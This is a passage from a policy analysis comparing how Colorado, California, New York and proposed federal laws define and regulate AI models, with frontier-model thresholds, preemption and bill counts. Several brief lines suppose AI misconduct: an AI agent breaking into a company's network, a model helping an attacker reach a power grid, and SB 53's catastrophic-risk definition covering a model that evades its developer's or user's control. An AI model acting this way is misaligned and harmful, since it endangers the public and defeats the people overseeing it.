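| GPT-6 Astra | AI system, high-risk in some uses | Covered ADMT in some uses |

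The flood model uses no personal data, so it does not meet the first condition for ADMT. This would still be true if a lender combined its forecasts with applicants' addresses to decide on mortgages. The lender's program would be covered ADMT, with the flood model as a component. Google would count as a developer only if it had designed or marketed the model for that kind of use, or agreed to that use in a contract.

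The clinical tools are harder to classify from the definitions alone. A sepsis score is ADMT because it guides a judgment about an individual. It is covered, however, only if it materially influences a decision about the provision of health care or access to it. A hospital that used the score to choose who got its last intensive-care bed would clearly be deciding access. An alert that only prompts a nurse to check on a patient might be too routine to count.

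The answer makes little difference to most hospitals. Although health care is a covered domain, the Colorado General Assembly exempted organisations covered by the main federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions. These organisations include health insurance plans and most hospitals and doctors, but health-care providers are exempt only if they operate from within Colorado. Exempt organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and explain how they use covered ADMT to decide who gets financial help. A separate exemption applies to medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration.

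The 2024 act had a hospital exemption too, but it applied only to recommendations "not considered to be high risk". Nearly all the act's duties concerned high-risk systems, so the exemption relieved hospitals of few of them.

The 2026 act applies to GPT-6 Astra only when someone uses its output to decide something about an individual. An employer that had the model rank job applicants would be deploying covered ADMT, with the same duties as an employer that used a simple regression. A company that used it to write software would have no duties under the act, and OpenAI would have none because of the model's hacking ability alone. If an AI agent broke into another company's network, the act would not apply, because nobody would have used its output to make such a decision. The California and New York laws on frontier models address dangers of that kind, using quite different definitions.

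The personal-data condition also excludes some harmful predictions by narrow tools. People could die if a flood forecast failed to warn their town, even if the tool processed none of their data and no one used it to make a decision about any of them. A state that wanted minimum standards for flood forecasts would need a separate law.

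## California and New York: defining only the largest models

California and New York have passed laws to address the risk that a very capable general-purpose model could help cause a catastrophe, which Colorado's acts leave out. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws use almost identical definitions, which differ from those in each state's earlier text. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, and New York replaced a statute about three months after its governor had signed it. Those earlier texts defined the models they covered by size. The current laws also require a model to be general-purpose, which would matter for any narrow tool that grew very large.

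### SB 1047 and its "covered models"

The vetoed bill was California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, reproduces the text. The bill's main duties applied to developers of "covered models". An AI model was a covered model if it met two conditions:

- Training it took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.
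- That much computing would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million.

The two main figures imply a price:

$100 million ÷ 10²⁶ operations = $1 per 10¹⁸ operations

While computing costs more than $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the compute figure determines which models count, because any model above 10²⁶ operations also costs over $100 million. Once the price falls below $1, the dollar figure determines it. At 50 cents, for example, a model would need more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to count. Computing usually gets cheaper, so the amount of it needed to count would probably have risen over time without any amendment. From 2027 a state agency could also have reset the compute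 figure but not the dollar figure, as *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to a dangerous new model that cost $100 million or less to train.

The definition did not require a covered model to be general-purpose, although legislators clearly had such models in mind. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which examined the bill, described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations came out the following February.

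Before training began, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

### Newsom's objection to size

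In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected the bill's definition for two opposing reasons.

He argued that the bill would miss dangerous systems. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also argued that it would burden harmless activity, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

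There is evidence for the worry about specialised models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. These were far from being weapons, since someone would still have to make the chemicals and release them. But the system was specialised, and it came years before any known model passed 10²⁶ operations.

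In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom was complaining that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both complaints can be true, because one definition can be over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once. Wiener's better point was that the companies acknowledge the risks and, without the bill, would face only voluntary commitments. His office also stressed that the bill covered only systems that cost over $100 million to train, which addresses the worry about burdening small companies but not the worry about small models.

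In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized regulating how models are used instead of regulating the models themselves. He argued that if a company carelessly builds a dangerous model, the state has no good way to enforce limits on what people later do with it, let alone on what the model does. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and weapons, because criminals won't obey limits on use, but much less so for hiring or lending, where the users are employers and banks that regulators can identify.

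Newsom's criteria are good ones for a law like Colorado's, but SB 1047 was about a different danger. Epic's sepsis score would be one of the first systems to qualify for regulation under his criteria, because it works in a high-risk setting and uses sensitive data. But a language model that helped a stranger find a way into a power company's network might meet none of them until the attack began.

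Newsom was right that the definition missed some dangerous models, but that was a weak reason to veto the bill. A rule that misses some dangers can still reduce others, and he offered no evidence that the public would relax because of it. The sponsors could have partly addressed his objection by keeping the wording of an earlier draft, which also covered "other models with similar capabilities", according to the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. Removing those words helped developers predict whether the bill covered them, but made the objection about small models harder to answer.

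### SB 53 and its layers

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law's definitions build on one another, and developers that meet more of them have more duties. The table is based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

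| Layer | What it takes | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | None |
| Foundation model | An AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | None by itself |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Its developer must publish a basic report on release, report serious incidents, not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who raise concerns |
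| Frontier model from a large frontier developer | The developer and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | All of the above, plus a published safety framework that the developer must follow, summaries of its risk assessments, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns |

The basic report contains little more than the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

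The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have duties under the act but could not be fined under it for neglecting them. Its safety staff could still sue if the company retaliated against them.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold, so some duties begin well before release. Computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) counts toward the threshold along with the original run. Including these later stages is sensible because developers now do much more of their work there and could otherwise leave it out of the total.

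The protections for safety staff are slightly wider than the other duties because they cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. The act would therefore protect an OpenAI employee responsible for safety incidents who reported such a risk from a small general-purpose model, but not someone in the same job at a start-up that had never trained a frontier model.

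The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the scope further. The term covers a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. If a flood forecast failed to warn a town, more than 50 people could die, but the model would not have done any of these things.

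California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguishes "predictive AI", trained on small, specific datasets, from generative AI, and gives Netflix's viewing suggestions as an example of the former. The act's opening findings refer more loosely to the potential of AI, "including new advances in foundation models", to improve medicine and wildfire forecasting. The loose wording does no harm, because findings impose no duties and an ordinary wildfire forecasting tool isn't a foundation model.

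### What changed between the veto and the signature

SB 53 kept the compute figure from the bill that Newsom had rejected. In its findings, the legislature accepted part of his objection, acknowledging that foundation models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that California may then need another law. But the current definition does not cover such models. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million.

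The act is also harder to adapt than SB 1047 would have been, even though Newsom had called adaptability "critical". An expert group that he set up after the veto recommended ways to update the thresholds and, if necessary, replace compute with another measure. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and may include definitions based on capability. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

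The lighter duties in SB 53 therefore explain Newsom's signature better than its definition does. The law has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model. A rough threshold matters less when crossing it mainly means having to publish documents, most of which the largest developers were already producing.

Some critics of SB 1047 viewed the later bills more favourably for similar reasons. *What's up with the States?*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter article by an early opponent of SB 1047, calls SB 53 and New York's bill "technically sophisticated". Written before either governor had signed, it favours thresholds based on the company because they cover the largest developers with little risk to start-ups. It also warns that the most advanced developer of 2030 might build models for robots, which these laws would then regulate almost by accident. Whether the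 laws covered such models would depend on how a court interpreted "generality of output" for a model whose only outputs were movements.

### New York's two texts

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after negotiating changes to be made in a separate amendment. She signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's copy shows that the amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, so it may have been in force for about a week.

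Counsel Stack still carries the original definitions, which differ from the current ones in several ways.

| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | The federal definition of 2020 | California's wording |
| Generality | Not required | Required, through "foundation model" |
| Compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Money | Over $100 million for the computing in the final training run | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties only |
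| Distilled models | Frontier models if distilled from a larger one at a computing cost of over $5 million | Not mentioned |

The original version defined an AI model in almost the same words as Executive Order 14110. That wording covers regression, so only the compute and cost thresholds excluded the sepsis score.

The current revision of the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), dated 3 April 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. Its three conditions for a foundation model match California's word for word. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) still showed this revision on 14 November 2026.

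The duties in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) also follow California's two tiers. Unlike California's law, New York's act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and doesn't protect whistleblowers.

The more important change to the definition is that it dropped the rule on distilled models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law leaves these models out. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that drafters had added the rule because of R1, a cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CSIS doubts that the rule would have worked for long, since developers might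 find other ways to make small models powerful that a definition naming only distillation would not cover.

The criticism of the wording is fair, but New York removed the wording without replacing it. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk. The definitions in New York and California don't give any official that power, so a distilled model with most of a frontier model's abilities falls outside both laws unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

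### A weather model at frontier scale

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a weather model on decades of satellite images, radar and weather-station records. The model outputs only forecasts of temperature, wind, rain and pressure. At the price implied by SB 1047, the training would cost $200 million.

This storm-forecasting model would have been a covered model under SB 1047 because it infers its outputs from data and exceeds both the compute and cost thresholds. The company would have needed a way to shut it down completely and an outside auditor to check its precautions every year. Turning off a storm forecast as a hurricane approached would be dangerous, though the bill did tell developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

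The original RAISE Act would also have covered the model, since a forecast is a prediction and the figures are the same. The company would have had to write a protocol for testing whether its model could help create weapons or commit crimes by itself. There would have been almost nothing to test, because even someone who wanted a wind forecast to plan a poison gas release could already get an ordinary one for free.

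SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both exclude the model, and would even if the company used a hundred times as much compute, because their compute thresholds apply only to foundation models. A foundation model must meet all three conditions, and this one was not designed for generality of output, so it is excluded whether or not decades of weather records count as a "broad data set".

The model would be harder to classify if the company designed it so that others could adapt it to predict river flow, air pollution, crop yields and ocean waves. Those are arguably distinctive tasks, but the company could reasonably answer that every output is a measurement of the Earth's surface or atmosphere. Neither statute explains how general the output has to be. The European Commission's test gives a clearer result, because a model that can't produce language, images or video fails it.

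New York's rules also depend on who builds the model. Both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to people and nongovernmental organisations, so a national weather service could train the same model without any duties under the Act. The original version also exempted accredited universities doing academic research, so among forecasters, only private ones would have had duties.

No known forecasting model is close to the compute threshold. Google's 2024 flood model used less than 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a similar model would need at least twenty million times as much compute to reach it. The generality requirement therefore doesn't yet exempt any existing forecasting model that the threshold would otherwise cover. Its advantage is that forecasting models could grow past the threshold and still fall outside the law.

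A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only on DNA and protein sequences would probably also fail the requirement, for the same reason as the weather model, although it could be far more dangerous. SB 1047 would have covered that model if training it cost enough. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it did not cover small specialised models, but the law he signed a year later probably does not cover large specialised models either.

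### The four systems

| System | AI model? | Foundation model? | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Duties in California or New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis scores | Yes, probably including the regression | No | No | None |
| Mammogram network | Yes | No | No | None |
| Google's flood model | Yes | No | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Those of a large frontier developer |

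Epic and Google both have revenue above $500 million, but their prediction tools still aren't covered, because the duties to publish assessments and report incidents apply only to a developer's frontier models. If Google has trained a version of Gemini above the threshold, it must produce documents for the two states about Gemini, but not about its flood prediction tools.

GPT-6 Astra's status is less certain under the two states' laws than under the EU AI Act. If the estimate of its training compute were ten times too high, the model would fall below the states' threshold but not the EU's. OpenAI would probably still be a large frontier developer because of its older GPT-4.5, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ operations. But the duty to publish risk assessments on release applies to each frontier model separately, so whether it covers GPT-6 Astra depends on that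 model's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

A hospital software company that builds a sepsis alert on GPT-6 Astra has no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

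This is slightly less obvious if the software company fine-tunes GPT-6 Astra, for example by using 10²² operations to train it further on medical notes. The operations counted for a frontier model include the original training run, so the fine-tuned version may count as a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power to train one, and the company has used less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. The better reading is that it has no duties. The result would have been the same, and simpler to reach, under SB 1047, which set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning.

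### How many models and developers

CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both developers are large enough for the heavier duties. Around fifteen more models were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which puts them in the EU's top tier but outside both state laws.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because Epoch AI can count only models for which it has enough information to make an estimate, and GPT-6 Astra came out after that count. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models, but none is among Epoch AI's three. Either they used less compute than the law's threshold, or nobody outside those companies has been able to show that they used more.

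New York will soon provide a partial official count. The New York State Senate's text of the act requires a new state office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company that should file and doesn't can be penalized $1,000 a day. Because the list will name only companies above the revenue figure, and not their models, it won't show how many models are above the threshold.

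### Michigan's test of spending

Most of the other state measures CSIS compares differ from California's more in the duties they impose than in their definitions. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved, requires outside evaluations, while a Massachusetts bill uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

According to CSIS, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover a model if its developer spent over $5 million on computing to build it and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the previous 12 months. The $5 million threshold seems intended to include cheap but capable models such as R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. The bill was still far from passing when CSIS wrote.

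Spending separates today's narrow tools from frontier models nearly as well as compute does. Google trained its 2024 flood model in about ten hours on one GPU, which costs less than $100 at a few dollars an hour. Google probably spends far more than $100 million a year on its other models, so only the $5 million figure would exclude the flood model, but the model's cost is far below that figure.

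However, the margin under Michigan's bill would shrink much sooner than California's. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, $5 million pays for 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the compute in SB 53. An ambitious company could plausibly spend that on a specialised model for medical images or proteins. Based on the spending figures alone, the bill would also cover the imagined weather model. CSIS thinks Michigan's legislators may drop the coverage of cheaper models before the bill passes, as New York's legislators did with distilled models.

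## The fight over preemption and the count of a thousand AI bills

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A preemption clause needs definitions as much as a law that imposes duties does. An overly broad definition burdens companies whose software was never the problem when it appears in a law that imposes duties, but in a preemption clause it removes state rules unrelated to the reason for preempting. The moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 had this flaw, because its definitions covered a sepsis risk score at least as clearly as a frontier model.

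### The ten-year moratorium

The House approved the moratorium on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of a budget package. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) explains that the moratorium accompanied $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. Such packages avoid the Senate's filibuster but can deal only with spending, revenue and debt. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, therefore defended the moratorium as "a necessary term and condition" of the spending.

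The text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Which laws it covered depended on four definitions.

| Term | Definition | Epic's sepsis score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The federal definition of 2020 | Yes | Yes when it makes decisions or recommendations, less clearly when it writes text |
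| AI model | A software component that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" | Yes | Yes, with the same doubt |
| AI system | "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates at least partly using AI | Yes, along with the record software around it | Yes, with the same doubt |
| Automated decision system | A process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues "a simplified output" to materially influence or replace human decisions | Yes | Only in some uses, such as ranking job applicants |

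The last definition gives "a score, classification, or recommendation" as examples of simplified outputs, which fits the sepsis score almost perfectly. Statistical modelling is enough to meet the definition, so nobody would have needed to argue about whether regression counts. The definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" closely follow President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked four months earlier. They did little harm in that order because its main duties depended on a much narrower term, but the moratorium had no such term.

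### What the states would have lost

The clause exempted laws that ease the adoption of AI, some generally applicable laws, and provisions that carry criminal penalties. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that the criminal-penalty exemption was added late.

A general law could impose a requirement on AI only if it treated comparable systems without AI in the same way. A state could therefore have required hospitals to validate every method of predicting sepsis, including paper checklists, but could not have applied that requirement to software alone. Even the broader requirement might have been barred, because the text joined its conditions with "and". Read literally, it also required a general law to have the "primary purpose and effect" of helping people deploy AI. A court would probably have rejected this reading because it would give the words about general laws almost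 no effect.

This exception was of little use for frontier models, because no comparable system works without AI. California's SB 53, which became law that September, relies on civil penalties, so the moratorium would have blocked it. Under the exception for criminal penalties, a state could have prosecuted a developer for failing to publish a safety plan, but could not have fined it in a civil case.

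In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, Haykel (2025) examined existing state laws one at a time. The moratorium would probably have voided an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law on disclosing the use of generative AI to consumers. It might have voided part of the Texas privacy act, which lets people opt out of automated profiling, and Maine's limits on facial surveillance by public bodies. California's and New Hampshire's rules for their own agencies would probably have survived, because they don't regulate interstate commerce. None of these six laws is about frontier models. Haykel accepts that preemption can spare companies a confusing mix of rules, but objects that the moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

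### Defeat in the Senate

Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband. Their June draft also dropped the exception for criminal penalties, according to Haykel. By the end of the month they had shortened the ban from ten years to a five-year "temporary pause" (Built In, *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*). Then Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support for the compromise, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The president signed the package without it on 4 July (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

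The margin exaggerates how much opposition there was to preemption itself. The Center for American Progress reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that by November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. That attempt failed too, and in December the president turned to an executive order against state AI laws.

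### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state. An employer can use one hiring procedure in Denver and another in Dallas, but OpenAI can't sensibly train a separate GPT-6 Astra for each state. If states make conflicting demands about the model itself, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, including people who had no vote on it.

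In *1,000 AI Bills*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Thierer (2025) base their case for preemption on this problem. They feared that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let one state dictate how companies develop AI nationally, since many leading developers are there. Their other main example is the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which they describe as requiring a yearly third-party inspection. If a handful of states passed their own equivalents, a developer might need a different auditor in each state, with each auditor using different measures.

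Supporters of preemption also argue that large companies can afford to comply with many sets of rules, while start-ups and open-source developers can't. They say terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions" make this worse, because courts in each state may interpret them differently. They also warn that delay could help China. Existing consumer-protection law would still apply, they argue, so people would have some remedy even if new AI rules were preempted.

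Congress set precedents when it stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet access in 1998 and limited federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight in 2004, while that industry was young. Frazier and Thierer would allow Congress to add "light-touch" rules later, including minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for a single light-touch federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

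The argument about a single national product is strong however many bills there are, because one demanding law in one large state would be enough to support it. The argument about start-ups is much weaker against frontier rules. SB 53 allows fines only against developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so it costs small companies little. The start-up argument is better against laws on hiring and lending software, which many small companies make.

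Events have also weakened the prediction about auditors. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's definitions and two tiers of duties, so the two states' rules for developers are much the same so far. Other states don't have to copy them, though, and Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluations that California's law does not.

Under a long freeze, states could no longer learn from each other's mistakes, a drawback that supporters tend to overlook. Hung (2026) argues for a "cooperative federalism" that values local experiments. Colorado, for example, replaced its 2024 law with a lighter one. Congress could have learned from that too, if it wanted a model for a national law on automated decisions.

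### What counts as an AI bill

Frazier and Thierer open by writing that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months of 2025, or almost eight a day. They are fairly careful about what this means. They call the bills "AI-related", say that the vast majority came from the states, and praise some for studying AI or promoting its use.

Other sources dropped these qualifications. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) refers to "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills", and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* refers to "approximately 1,000 regulatory AI bills". The investment firm a16z wrote more precisely that "some of" the thousand bills would impose significant costs on developers and deployers in other states.

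The figure is sound as a count of bills that mention AI in some way. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 1,136 by late November in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* later raised the year's total to 1,208. But MultiState's category is deliberately broad. It includes study groups, budget items for AI education, self-driving cars, facial recognition and "right to compute" bills, which protect people's freedom to use computing power.

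Several groups have tried to find out how many of the bills actually regulate AI companies. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, Consumer Federation of America, 2025) used a Vanderbilt University database and compared it with a narrower tracker run by the IAPP. *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) counted only bills likely to matter to private companies that build or use AI. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, Institute for Family Studies, 2026) examined laws states had already enacted.

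| Count | What it includes | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, November 2025 | Anything related to AI | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt database, August 2025 | Anything related to AI | 1,065 | 219 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP tracker, July 2025 | Bills that apply only to private organisations, and apply generally | 56 | 6 |
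| Hayden, 2023 to 2025 | Enacted laws related to AI, except those on self-driving vehicles | Not counted | 276 |

The totals fall from over a thousand to 56 because the definition of an AI bill narrows. Differences in definition can also make two broad counts disagree. Vanderbilt counted 83 more enacted laws than MultiState even though its count stopped three months earlier, probably because it included laws with a looser connection to AI.

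Two 12% figures from these counts are easy to confuse. MultiState's 136 laws are 12% of the 1,136 bills (its page mistakenly says 10%). Hayden also found that 33 of the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, or 12%, specifically regulate developers or deployers. Neither figure is the share of AI laws that target developers. Hayden's 33 covers duties on companies that use AI, such as insurers, as well as duties on developers such as OpenAI.

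Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, looked into the bills themselves for *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025). Adler estimated that about 40% are not really about AI, and that about 90% of the others place no specific requirements on AI developers. Applied to a thousand bills, these figures give:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 60 bills with specific requirements for developers

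Adler also estimated that about 80% of state bills fail, which would leave around 12 laws. MultiState sorted the laws from 2025 and found a similar number, ten, that place duties on developers. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since Adler's percentages are rough. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier development specifically.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* sorted bills by whether they regulate the model or its use. A bill regulates the model if it sets rules for how developers design, train or evaluate the core software. Roughly three-quarters of the bills the center examined regulate what people do with AI systems. That leaves up to about a quarter that regulate models, which is more than Adler's estimate for developers. The two figures measure different things in different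 sets of bills, so they don't contradict each other.

These groups have different politics, and some of them want federal preemption, so it would be hard to dismiss all their findings as spin by supporters of regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests a federal framework for rules on models, and Hayden accepts that carefully limited preemption could be useful. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also found that states were mostly solving concrete problems. They list state agencies' use of AI and the protection of consumers and children among the main subjects.

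### From a thousand bills to a burden on frontier developers

MultiState's breakdown of the 136 laws shows what the large total is made of:

- 65 deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or spread them.
- 19 place duties only on government bodies.
- 26 contain no duties at all.
- 26 place duties on private developers or deployers.

Most of the last group are narrow. Texas, for example, requires health-care practitioners to check information from AI before adding it to a patient's record. That law affects a doctor who uses the mammogram network but not how OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 is the only item on the whole list that is specifically about frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month later.

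The count of a thousand bills doesn't show that states are smothering frontier development, because the term "AI bill" covers laws against fake pornography as well as laws that burden companies training language models. Most bills also fail, and the total doesn't show whether those that pass conflict. Fifty identical laws would be a nuisance, but they would not force a company to do incompatible things. Adler reasonably asks critics to point out the contradictions directly.

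People were still citing bill counts in March 2026. Hayden quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who cited 1,200 bills that month and described fifty states going in fifty directions. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), also from March, called over 800 new bills "a remarkable volume of regulatory interest".

Some of the replies are weak as well. Winters and Weiland point out that a thousand bills are only 0.4% of the bills state legislators introduce in a year. But a company still has to follow the laws that apply to it, however many other bills deal with roads and schools. Their figures on which bills passed are much more useful.

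The International Center for Law & Economics identifies a better reason to worry, which is that a rule about use can act as a rule about the model. If a state makes developers jointly liable for fraud that others commit with their models, a victim can collect the full damages from the developer. Although the statute appears to be about fraud, the developer may have to change the model to avoid paying, and the change would affect users everywhere. Counting only bills that mention model training would miss such a statute. xAI made a similar argument about Colorado's first law, but weakened it by describing how it adjusts Grok for particular products.

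Chatbot laws are another partial exception. California and New York both require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about harming themselves, and California also requires the chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. A frontier developer that sells such a chatbot has to comply with both states' laws, but it can usually do so by changing the product, without training a new model.

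The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is best supported among users of narrow tools, where frontier developers are least involved. In 2025, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas all passed laws about software that health insurers use to decide whether treatment is necessary. Nebraska forbids an insurer's reviewers to deny care solely because of an AI-based algorithm. Maryland has a similar rule and adds reviews and audits of the software. Texas forbids reviewers to let an automated system make the adverse decision. An insurer in all three states needs lawyers to work out whether one procedure satisfies all three laws. If it wanted a uniform rule, it could ask Congress for one that covers only this kind of software.

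### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

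The freeze was narrower than the 2025 one because it left out laws about how people use AI. But dividing laws by development and use does not separate frontier models from narrow tools. Suppose a state required Epic to test each new sepsis model on patients of every age group before selling it. On its face, that law regulates the development of an AI model, so the draft would have frozen it along with SB 53, but it would not have frozen a law on how hospitals use GPT-6 Astra.

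The draft pleased few people. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is also a House Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

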